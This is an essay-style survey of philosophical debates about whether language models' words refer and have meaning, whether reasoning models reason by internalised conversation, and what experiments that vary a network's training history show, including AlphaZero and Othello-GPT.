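1. Luke's message is about Peano, although the only thing he has read about Peano is false.
2. So a person can refer to someone without having met them, knowing anything important about them or being able to tell them apart from other people.
3. What links Luke's word to Peano is its history. He got it from a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself.
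4. The words in a model's training text have the same histories.
5. So if a model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

The first step is hard to deny. Luke's one belief about Peano is really true of Gödel, so if names referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, his message would be about Gödel and true, when in fact it is about Peano and false. It would still be about Peano even if Luke were also wrong about what Peano's friends called him. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, imagine such a case, in which both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and later writers gave them the names we use.

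Mandelkern and Linzen reply to the view that a model cannot talk about apples because it has never seen or tasted one. They don't claim to have shown that models refer, because they are unsure whether models belong to the linguistic community. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which counts in favour of membership. Perhaps members must also be able to draw the usual conclusions from a word, such as that an elm is a tree. This requirement is unlikely to exclude models, since they learn connections between words better than anything else.

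They end with Izzy, a man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and lets him send messages with his brainwaves. He gradually learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" and, like Luke, that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Most people would probably agree that Izzy can refer to Peano, so a lack of sensory contact does not seem to prevent reference. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and people answer his messages. It is less clear whether a language model can refer, since it may not want anything and learned most of its words from text addressed to others.

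### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument that language models' words don't mean what human speakers' words mean is in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen anything on the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself. Bender and Koller thought it could keep up small talk but would fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. They concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone.

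Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. This counts against Bender and Koller's prediction, but their conclusion might still be true, because something could give plausible answers without meaning anything by them. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore consider a version of the story in which the castaways may never notice the octopus.

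A language model's words could refer to things even if Bender and Koller are right that the model has not learned what those words mean. Bender and Koller ask whether a learner could work out from text alone how words relate to the world, and they have in mind more than reference, including what speakers intend to communicate. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the learner's words in fact refer to things. Luke could not have worked out from his article who Peano was, yet he referred to him. Similarly, a tourist who reads a Hungarian sentence aloud from a phrasebook may have asked for a pharmacy without knowing which word means "pharmacy".

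Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that if Bender and Koller's octopus were clever enough, it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a hidden process. The networks developed internal states that matched what an ideal observer would believe about the process. This suggests that a learner can discover a good deal about the source of a text from the text alone. However, many different things could share the same structure, so the octopus might know how the parts of a catapult are related without knowing that they are wood and rope. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about whether the octopus represents the catapult.

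### Theories made for creatures with ancestors

Philosophers developed their theories of reference by thinking about people, and some of the details may not apply to AI. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) gives the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's connections, of which there are about 150,000, but they don't answer her question.

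Cappelen and Dever think Lucie should instead look at how SmartCredit is related to the people and things around it. For instance, its programmers trained it on millions of old cases in which human assessors had scored real applicants. They think she is making the same mistake as someone who examines a banknote's threads to find out why it is valuable. Ilyenkov said much the same about gold coins.

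Cappelen and Dever don't think philosophers can simply apply existing externalist theories to the AI system SmartCredit. On one such theory, a man sees a snake as a snake, and not just as a thin striped shape, partly because his ancestors had to avoid snakes. AI systems have no such ancestors. Cappelen and Dever recommend looking for the more general pattern of which the human case is one example, then asking whether AI systems fit it, a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. Mandelkern and Linzen see less need for this method, since they think the standard theories already give some support to the view that language models refer.

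It seems reasonable to revise the theories, but hard to know where to stop. Aliens without mouths or ears might well talk to one another, so mouths and ears are not essential to language, but this doesn't show that intentions are inessential too. If we drop every requirement that AI systems fail to meet, we are simply assuming that their words refer.

### Which bat is stuck in the window?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) is the most direct attack on the idea that models refer. It argues that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

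Suppose Sita sees a dark shape and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal, but everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to say that Sita's statement is false. If so, what "bat" means when she says it depends on what she has in mind, even when her listeners naturally understand it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the point is general, because any sound or mark could mean countless things, and something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions. For example, "boot" may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on which English the speaker is using.

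If Kripke was right, names need an intention too. Luke must intend to use "Peano" for the same man as in the article. If a model cannot intend this, the name's history connects Luke's use of "Peano" to that man, but not the model's use.

Cappelen and Dever try to explain what names stand for without appealing to intentions. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a name can stand for whatever was the main source of the information a system received about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, then a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could probably answer this by also counting information from the current conversation, but they would then need a rule for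 deciding whether that or the training information matters more.

### A child who has never met her great-uncle

One might object that small children refer to people without having such sophisticated intentions. Suppose a three-year-old's mother tells her that her great-uncle Oskar, in Chile, has a boat, and the girl repeats this to her teacher. She has told the teacher something about Oskar, even though she has never met him, doesn't know what a linguistic community is and couldn't explain what a name does.

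Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this, because the intentions they require may be implicit. On their account, it is enough that the girl acquired a concept of Oskar from her mother and that this concept explains why she says his name. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a requirement this weak might be necessary, and they warn against demanding more of models than of children. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a model has anything like the girl's idea of Oskar.

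Millière and Buckner describe several recent proposals that require even less. Jessica Pepp argues that people can pass on a word's reference by mechanical repetition, without any intention. This would make reference easy for models, but would also make it harder to explain why a parrot that squawks "Oskar" has not referred to Oskar. Steffen Koch argues instead that a model's design can replace the intention. The intention was supposed to keep later uses of a name consistent with earlier ones, and developers build models to continue the patterns in their training text. This suggestion is promising because it explains what the intention is for and how something else could serve the same purpose.

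Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare language models to libraries and printing presses, whose pages mean something because people wrote the originals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, since the copier preserves what Carson wrote. But a model's sentences are often new, so there is no original whose meaning it could preserve. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that even a new sentence is made of existing words.

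Lederman and Mahowald themselves notice a different problem. A model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and make up names for its parts. Nobody has used those names for those parts before, so the model cannot have inherited their reference. People can introduce a new name, as Feynman's parents did, but they do it by intending to name something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore suggest that models may have intentions after all, if that best explains their behavior.

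### What happens to the word inside the model

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. The tokens that a model processes often don't match the smallest meaningful parts of the language. The model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Developers train the model to predict tokens from start to finish, and the same kind of network could equally well process proteins or brain scans. A New Yorker who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University remembers which train to take, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model has only information about which tokens go together.

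The point about "bat" is true only of the first step. Millière and Buckner explain that the network starts with a general vector for each token, then adjusts it layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens. By the later layers, the vector for "bat" in a sentence about caves can be very different from the one in a sentence about cricket.

Models also appear to have information about more than particular strings of tokens. In work described by Goldstein and Levinstein, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku processed text. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that most differences between the languages arose at the final step. A feature that responds to words in three languages looks more like a concept than a record of which tokens go together. The model also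 combined separately stored facts to answer a question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a concept-like feature is still not an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein would partly agree, because they think beliefs, desires and intentions also require stable dispositions to act. They find the evidence on whether models have such dispositions inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can make and carry out plans, but their answers can vary with small changes in the prompt.

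Others are more confident. Nuhu Osman Attah argues that a model's architecture can support communicative intentions if we define an intention by what it does. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever note that people constantly describe chatbots as answering questions. They argue that we should take these descriptions literally and that nobody can answer a question without beliefs and intentions. But as Mandelkern and Linzen point out, people also say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, so ordinary usage is not very strong evidence.

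If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that chatbots produce meaningless text, they still have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, the reader assumes "bats" means the animals, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. This explains how people can learn from meaningless text. Their view also implies that a chatbot that invents a court case has not, strictly speaking, said anything false.

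A model's defenders might also argue that words can have meaning without referring to anything. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that many words get their meaning from how they are connected with other words. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though no such machine exists, and a model could learn the phrase's connections from text. The idea works best for a word like "and", whose meaning seems to consist in the conclusions people draw with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and" without meaning anything, so the pattern gives the word its meaning only if it connects sentences that already have meaning, which they think a model's sentences lack.

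### States that track facts

What a model's words mean is a separate question from what its internal states represent. The words in a photocopied book about birds refer to birds, although nothing inside the copier represents a bird. So a model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano even if none of its internal states represents him.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some internal states of language models represent things in the world. They call the problem of how this is possible the vector grounding problem. In their solution, published in final form in 2026, a state that represents something must carry information about that thing and must have been useful in training because it carried that information. The second condition comes from theories like Dretske's and Millikan's.

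The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model's states can carry information about uranium in a similarly indirect way, since people who knew about uranium wrote some of the model's training text.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training. In their simplest example, judges rank a model's answers only by accuracy. Suppose the model is asked how long to boil an egg on a high mountain. If an internal state helps it account for the altitude, the judges will prefer its answers, and training will strengthen the state's influence. Success depends on how water boils on mountains as well as on which words usually go together. The state therefore acquires the function of tracking something about the world, and it can fail to do so.

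But judges choose the answer they believe to be accurate. If most of them think that people use only a tenth of their brains, training will reward the model for agreeing. It is then unclear whether the function of the model's states is to track facts about the brain or opinions about it, much as it was unclear whether the rat's brain represented an apple, food or a thud. Coelho Mollo and Millière might say that the facts usually explain the judges' opinions, which is true for boiling eggs but not for every subject. The problem is less serious when a program scores the model's code by running it, because code that crashes will fail regardless of anyone's opinion. If this kind of training gives internal states content, it does so with very little help from people.

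In 2024, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod also objected that models get most of their impressive abilities from pretraining, so it would be odd if a relatively minor later procedure determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and ability are separate, since many simple animals have states that represent things and a complicated system could do impressive things without representing anything. Dretske's rat also supports their reply, because its brain cells already responded to thuds before a few successful evenings gave them the function of indicating apples.

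### Learning a board game from lists of moves

Pretraining might be enough in some cases for a model's words to mean what human speakers' words mean. The model is trained to predict the next token, and it can often do this more efficiently by keeping track of the situation a text describes than by memorising sentences, because people can describe the same situation in many ways.

The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the program was wrong 1.7% of the time. Neel Nanda and colleagues later altered this activity so that a disc belonging to one player counted as the other's. The model's predicted moves changed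 to fit the altered board, so it was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

Most writing lacks the strict rules of Othello, so Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pretraining can give states this kind of content in limited areas. Goldstein and Levinstein go further and treat the reduction of prediction error in general as a kind of selection. They also cite Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that the text-trained Llama-2 models have internal states corresponding to the locations of cities and the dates of events. These states clearly carry information about the world, but it is harder to show that training preserved them because they tracked real places, and not just because they helped predict what people write about those places.

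Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with identical weights to separate pretraining from post-training. The first model has gone through both stages. The second has only been pretrained and has the same weights by coincidence. On their theory, any states that owe their content to post-training have that content in the first model but lack it in the second. A third model, whose weights matched by chance before any training, would be like Swampman, and none of its states would represent anything.

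Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that the connection between a representation and a thing in the world is the right one to seek, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary on the Brains Blog, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Their theory may therefore give content to an oven thermostat. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't think that having content is enough for having a mind.

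The summary also raises the more troubling possibility that, because models learn so differently from people, their internal states may track features of the world for which people have no concepts. A model's word "cup" could then refer to cups, because people use it for cups, while the internal state that produced the word tracked something slightly different.

### Two models and two kinds of water

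Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. A model trained on this community's texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours. They take this as evidence that training does not make models sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the description but draw another conclusion. Suppose that in 1750 people on Earth and Twin Earth had written exactly the same texts, and somebody trained one model on each planet's texts. The two models would be identical. But if words keep the reference they had in the community that wrote the texts, the first model's "water" would refer to H2O and the second's to XYZ. The duplicates claim would then be true of models' words, whether or not models have thoughts.

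The difference would not depend on conversations the models had taken part in, since they might not have had any. If Mandelkern and Linzen's argument succeeds and learning from a community's texts is enough to join that community, a model could refer to Peano in the first sentence it produced. Luke could also refer to Peano after reading a single sentence and before discussing it with anyone, but he had already been talking to other people for years.

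## Whether AI systems reason by internalised conversation

Unlike the child in Vygotsky's theory, language models learn mostly from exchanges they took no part in. Some researchers have tried to give AI systems a history more like the child's. Others think some models already reason by something like an inner conversation, although nobody designed them to, because the steps they write out before answering often read like several people arguing.

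### Agents that learn to talk to themselves

*Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design, based on Vygotsky's account, for AI agents that choose their own goals instead of pursuing one that a programmer has set. Earlier agents of this kind resembled Piaget's picture of the child, who learns mainly by exploring the physical world, and they rarely came up with a goal unlike anything they had already experienced. Colas and colleagues would surround the agent with people, or programs standing in for people, who describe what it does and give it instructions and advice. The agent would learn to act on this language, then to produce similar language itself, and finally to guide its own behaviour with it when alone.

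IMAGINE, an agent that Colas and colleagues built in 2020, already did some of this. Suppose a simulated partner describes the agent as grasping a blue block and, later, as putting a green block on the table. The agent learns to produce such descriptions, recombines their words into "grasp a green block", and tries to do that. Colas and colleagues report that inventing goals this way made the agent's exploration more structured and helped it cope with new instructions.

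IMAGINE is fairly close to Vygotsky's account, because the agent gets descriptions from a partner before it produces its own. But the partner only comments, so it has no part of the task to hand over, whereas the girl's father did part of the counting himself and gradually left it to her. Colas and colleagues also accepted that exposure to culture might not be enough and that agents might need some built-in capacity for doing things jointly, much as Tomasello thinks babies do.

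In 2023 Colas and others replaced the simulated partner with a language model, in an agent called LMA3, which Buckner describes in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. The agent works in a kitchen that exists only as text. Language models describe what it has done and suggest new goals, such as using all three types of potato in one dish. This produces a good variety of goals, but it departs from Vygotsky's account, in which a child forms inner speech from her own conversations. LMA3 instead starts with a language model already trained on millions of other people's texts.

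Buckner welcomes this arrangement. He doubts that a language model could be an agent by itself, since it has no lasting memories or stable goals and blends the views of many writers. He suggests that it could do for a larger system what inner speech does for a person, such as keeping track of a plan and directing attention. One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One component describes the scene in English, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model uses this running commentary to write the next step. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint about the problem, the language model's next step was to find a lighter one.

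This is a lot like the boy in Vygotsky's experiment who had no blue pencil and told himself to wet the red one. The talk does a similar job in both cases but has a different origin. The boy had talked with other people for years before talking helped him draw, whereas Google's engineers connected the components and decided they would communicate in English.

### Arguments inside a chain of thought

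Reasoning models produce conversational text without anyone having to connect anything in this way. These are language models that developers have trained further, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The method works very well. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. Researchers still disagree about what the chain of thought contributes.

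Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, argue that these models reason well because they simulate a conversation between different points of view. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to six models. The main comparison was between two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and two ordinary models built from the same pretrained networks, which developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as judge and counted four conversational behaviours in each chain of thought:

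- Question-answering: a question followed by its answer.
- Perspective shift: a move to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: disagreement with something earlier, or a correction of it, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: an attempt to combine the conflicting views.

The table shows the percentage-point difference between the shares of chains of thought that contained each behaviour more than once. Kim and colleagues adjusted the figures for the problem and for text length, since any behaviour is more likely to recur in a longer text.

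| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | Not given in the main text | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The ordinary models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters and all showed little of this behaviour, so size alone does not produce it. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of it on harder problems, much as the children Vygotsky studied talked to themselves more when a task became harder, such as when they could not find any paper.

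In one task, the models had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought includes a version with "deep-seated", then an objection that this was not in the original, and later a complaint that "cast" is weaker than "flung". The judge identified seven perspectives in this chain of thought, including one for generating ideas and one for preserving the original meaning, but only one in DeepSeek-V3's text.

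### Turning up "Oh!"

Conversation might improve reasoning or merely accompany it. To find out, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model while it played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's activity down into thousands of simpler patterns called features. One of these features tends to become active at words like "Oh!", which express surprise or realisation, and about two thirds of its uses are in conversation. Kim and colleagues added it to the activity in one layer of the network at every token:

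*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ + *s* × *d*

Here *h*ₜ is the activity at token *t*, *d* is the pattern that makes up the feature, and *s* is the strength. Setting *s* to 10 raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Setting it to −10 lowered accuracy to 23.8% and made the behaviours less common. Randomly chosen conversational features also improved accuracy, by about four percentage points more than randomly chosen features of other kinds.

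Kim and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which had been through pretraining but no post-training. They rewarded it on Countdown according to the formula

*R* = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

where accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and format is 1 for setting out the working and the answer as instructed. Nothing in the reward favoured conversation. Over 250 steps of training, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and question-answering and conflict became more frequent. By step 120 the model was writing "we" and making remarks like "Again no luck". Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly increased at all.

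In their last experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models on worked solutions before training them with rewards. Some models learned from dialogues between two, three or four invented characters, and others from monologues about the same problems. The models that started with dialogues then learned Countdown faster.

| Model and step of training | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
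|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

### One voice or several

Someone working alone on a hard sum also asks herself questions, tries another approach and mutters "wait", all of which Kim and colleagues' definitions count as conversational. The judge's counts agreed fairly well with those of a human rater, with correlations from 0.63 for question-answering to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is evidence that the judge applied the definitions much as a person would, but not that the definitions distinguish a conversation from one person checking her work.

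Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't measure how often the judge would find a second speaker in a monologue, which is the mistake we should worry about here.

A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, accepts that the conversational behaviour is real and useful but lists several possible explanations. The models may contain representations of different reasoners that really do exchange ideas. They may just have learned that certain turns of phrase are helpful. Or they may combine several hypotheses in a way that happens to read like a conversation. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's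 simulation of such a discussion. According to the post, social behaviours account for only about 20% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage in Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis.

The steering experiment has a similar problem. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results about six more times per problem. Checking helps whether or not a second voice does it, although Kim and colleagues' analysis suggests that checking and similar strategies explain less than a quarter of the improvement. The small effect of weakening the feature is also a little surprising. If the model normally solved these problems by conversing with itself, one might expect it to lose more than three percentage points when that behaviour was suppressed.

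It is also easy to misread what a feature does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that respond more strongly to reasoning than to other text. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into passages that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model and the data. A feature that seems to represent reconsidering may therefore only detect the word "wait". Kim and colleagues selected their feature instead for its use in conversation, so this result does not apply to it directly. But their feature also responds to short expressions, and it is not obvious that making a model write "Oh!" more often is equivalent to giving it a conversational partner.

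Changes of mind in a chain of thought may not even help. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) collected over a million chains of thought while training small models on crossword clues, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed strategy in only about 6.3% of them, and were usually less accurate when they did. The changes did not become more frequent with training. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' findings, but d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a stricter measure that required a clearly different strategy. Their models also improved only modestly, in one case from 31% to 35% on mathematics, and may not have learned enough to change strategy at the right moment.

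The same models did better when somebody else told them to think again. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had the model try again. When the model had been uncertain, this helped on all three kinds of problem, with a gain of 8.4 percentage points in mathematics. Vygotsky might have said that reconsidering was in the models' zone of proximal development. A simpler explanation is that they had more time to work on the problem.

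### Dialogue or extra computation

Chains of thought in general may help because of their length. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. Buckner describes a 2024 experiment in which Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained models to write meaningless dots before answering. With the dots, the models reached between 94% and 100% accuracy on two artificial tasks that they could not solve without them. Since the dots contain no conversation, the experiment shows that extra computation can sometimes be enough, though the models needed special training to use it. Kim and colleagues' adjustment for length counts against the simplest version of this explanation, on which more text is always better whatever it contains.

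In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) discuss this rival explanation but argue that models learn to reason well by internalising disagreements with others. They also argue that a model trained on flattering, agreeable conversations will have a poor inner critic. To test their hypothesis, they propose training some models on solitary reasoning and others on records of several agents settling a dispute, then giving both groups unfamiliar kinds of problem. They would consider the hypothesis false if the solitary reasoners did equally well.

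Kim and colleagues' comparison of dialogues with monologues is close to this test, and the results are mixed. The Llama model that started with monologues stayed far behind the one that started with dialogues. With Qwen, according to *A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, the two versions ended up at almost the same accuracy. Kim and colleagues also report that models tuned on Countdown dialogues learned to recognise false political headlines faster, which is an unfamiliar kind of problem. But they compared these models with ones that had received no worked solutions, so monologues might have helped just as much.

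The dialogues also differed from the monologues in more than the number of speakers. In Kim and colleagues' sample dialogue, one character says "Wait, let me recalculate". Their sample monologue goes straight to the right answer and confirms it. A model trained on the dialogues may therefore have had more practice at noticing mistakes. Monologues in which the speaker makes a mistake and recovers from it would be a better comparison.

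Even if the models do converse with themselves, they probably learned to do so from their pretraining text. Before Kim and colleagues began rewarding it, Qwen-2.5-3B had already been trained on a huge amount of text that includes people asking each other questions, disagreeing and correcting themselves. The rewards may have made the model use this kind of language more because it helped it reach correct answers. The model would still have learned to reason from other people's conversations, but by reading them rather than taking part. A more informative test would be to pretrain a model on text without dialogue, then reward it only for correct answers. If it also began to argue with itself, the usefulness of arguing would be a better explanation than the pretraining text.

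DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B date from 2025, and Kim and colleagues ran their training experiments on models with only three billion parameters. Developers have since trained much stronger reasoning models, which may work differently.

### A teacher for a small model

Other researchers have let models learn from a partner that responds to them. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a small model trained on 100 million words, chosen to be more like the language a child encounters. The model could write fairly grammatical English but was very bad at conversation. When the researchers asked what it liked to do in summer, it replied "What's the matter?" and soon wrote that it was getting angry.

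Salhan and colleagues had this model continue real telephone conversations. A larger teacher model rewrote each reply, and they trained the small model to favour the rewrite over its own version. Parents do something similar when a child says "two cup" and they answer "Yes, two cups". After five rounds, the best version of the model scored 0.496 on a combined measure of cohesion and vocabulary, compared with 0.425 for a model with no teacher. Two versions that handled longer stretches of text scored lower than the untaught model. Human evaluators found most of the dialogues grammatical and cohesive, but not appropriate or coherent. The untaught model had no other extra training in place of the teacher's corrections, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the corrections and how much from additional practice.

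In another experiment, Salhan and colleagues used a teacher that could control the difficulty of its language. It began with simple English and moved up through the levels of a European scale for language learners. They also ran the levels in reverse. The order made practically no difference, and after five rounds the average score on a set of language tests was 30.73 in both cases.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that teaching works best when it is slightly ahead of the learner, because the teacher followed a fixed timetable and took no account of what the small model could already do. The girl's father, by contrast, slowed down when she skipped "four". In preliminary experiments, Salhan and colleagues also found that models that had learned from fewer than 100 million words struggled to keep up an exchange with the teacher, and that rewards did not consistently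 improve them. This finding fits Vygotsky better, because it suggests that help may be of little use to a learner who is not ready for it.

Results from other work on interaction are mixed too. Salhan and colleagues built on a 2024 study in which a small model learned words better with a teacher's demonstrations. Musat and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models trained to resolve disagreements with a partner gained up to 29% more on reasoning tasks than they had from reasoning alone. They also warn that models debating one another often agree on a confident mistake, because each is more likely to agree with the other than to object. A model that internalised such a debate would presumably learn to accept its own answers rather than challenge them.

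### Which of Vygotsky's steps these systems take

In Vygotsky's account, a child first does something with another person, then takes over that person's part and talks herself through the activity aloud, and eventually does it silently. IMAGINE and the small model from Salhan and colleagues each had a partner of a sort, but the models that Kim and colleagues rewarded for solving Countdown had none. They received only a score, and nobody replied to what they wrote.

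Reasoning models produce something like talking aloud to oneself, and they do it more when a problem is hard. There are also signs of the later change to silent thought. The decline in perspective shifts after step 160 came as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. Musat and colleagues describe methods that gradually train a model to stop writing out its thoughts while keeping much of the benefit. Another method, Coconut, feeds a network's internal activity back into it instead of words. But children make the change without anyone planning it, whereas researchers designed these methods to save computation or to let a model keep several lines of reasoning open at once.

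None of these systems clearly takes over a partner's part, which is the step that matters most to Vygotsky. The models that learned from dialogues copied every character's lines from the beginning. Salhan and colleagues' small model learned to write better replies, but not to correct itself as the teacher had corrected it. Researchers could test for this step directly by training a model to propose solutions while a partner finds the mistakes, then removing the partner and seeing whether the model starts to look for mistakes itself. If taking part matters, it should do so more than a model that had received the same corrections as written examples.

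Such an experiment would still test skill. Kim and colleagues gave copies of the same network different histories, and the copies learned Countdown at different speeds. This is good evidence that the histories had an effect, but not that they are part of what gives the models' words or internal states their content.

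## What changes when an AI system's training history is changed

Nobody can raise the girl a second time without her father's lessons to see whether she still learns to count, but developers can run a similar test on a neural network. They can save its weights before training, then train one copy on one set of data and another copy on different data. They can also train networks with different starting weights or designs on exactly the same data.

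If copies of one network turn out differently after different training, their histories made a causal difference. A difference between distinct networks after the same training counts against full determination, provided it is a difference in content. Neither experiment tests the duplicates claim, because networks trained on different data almost never end up exactly alike inside. Researchers are also limited to measuring what a network does and how its internal activity is arranged. Two networks might be alike in both respects and still differ in content, as the models from Earth and Twin Earth might.

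### Chess without human examples

The most drastic change to a learner's history is to remove all examples from other people. The AI company DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice about strategy (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

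AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, and then picks a move. The weights are random at first, so the early games are very bad. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + a penalty for large weights

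where *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and *π* is the list of move probabilities that came out of the search. The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second brings its initial probabilities closer to what the search found. The improved network then plays better games, which become the next training data.

After four hours of self-play on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero was stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading program whose designers had built in a great deal of human knowledge. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. During training, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. A learner can therefore become extremely good at chess without any examples from other players, which refutes the necessity claim as applied to this skill.

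It is harder to say whether AlphaZero has thoughts about chess. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts inside the network. They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded facts about each one, such as whether a player could capture the queen and how the chess engine Stockfish would score the position. For each concept, they trained a simple program to predict the answer from AlphaZero's internal activity. Activity halfway through the network accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's score. The relative piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations were also close to those beginners learn, such as about five pawns for a rook.

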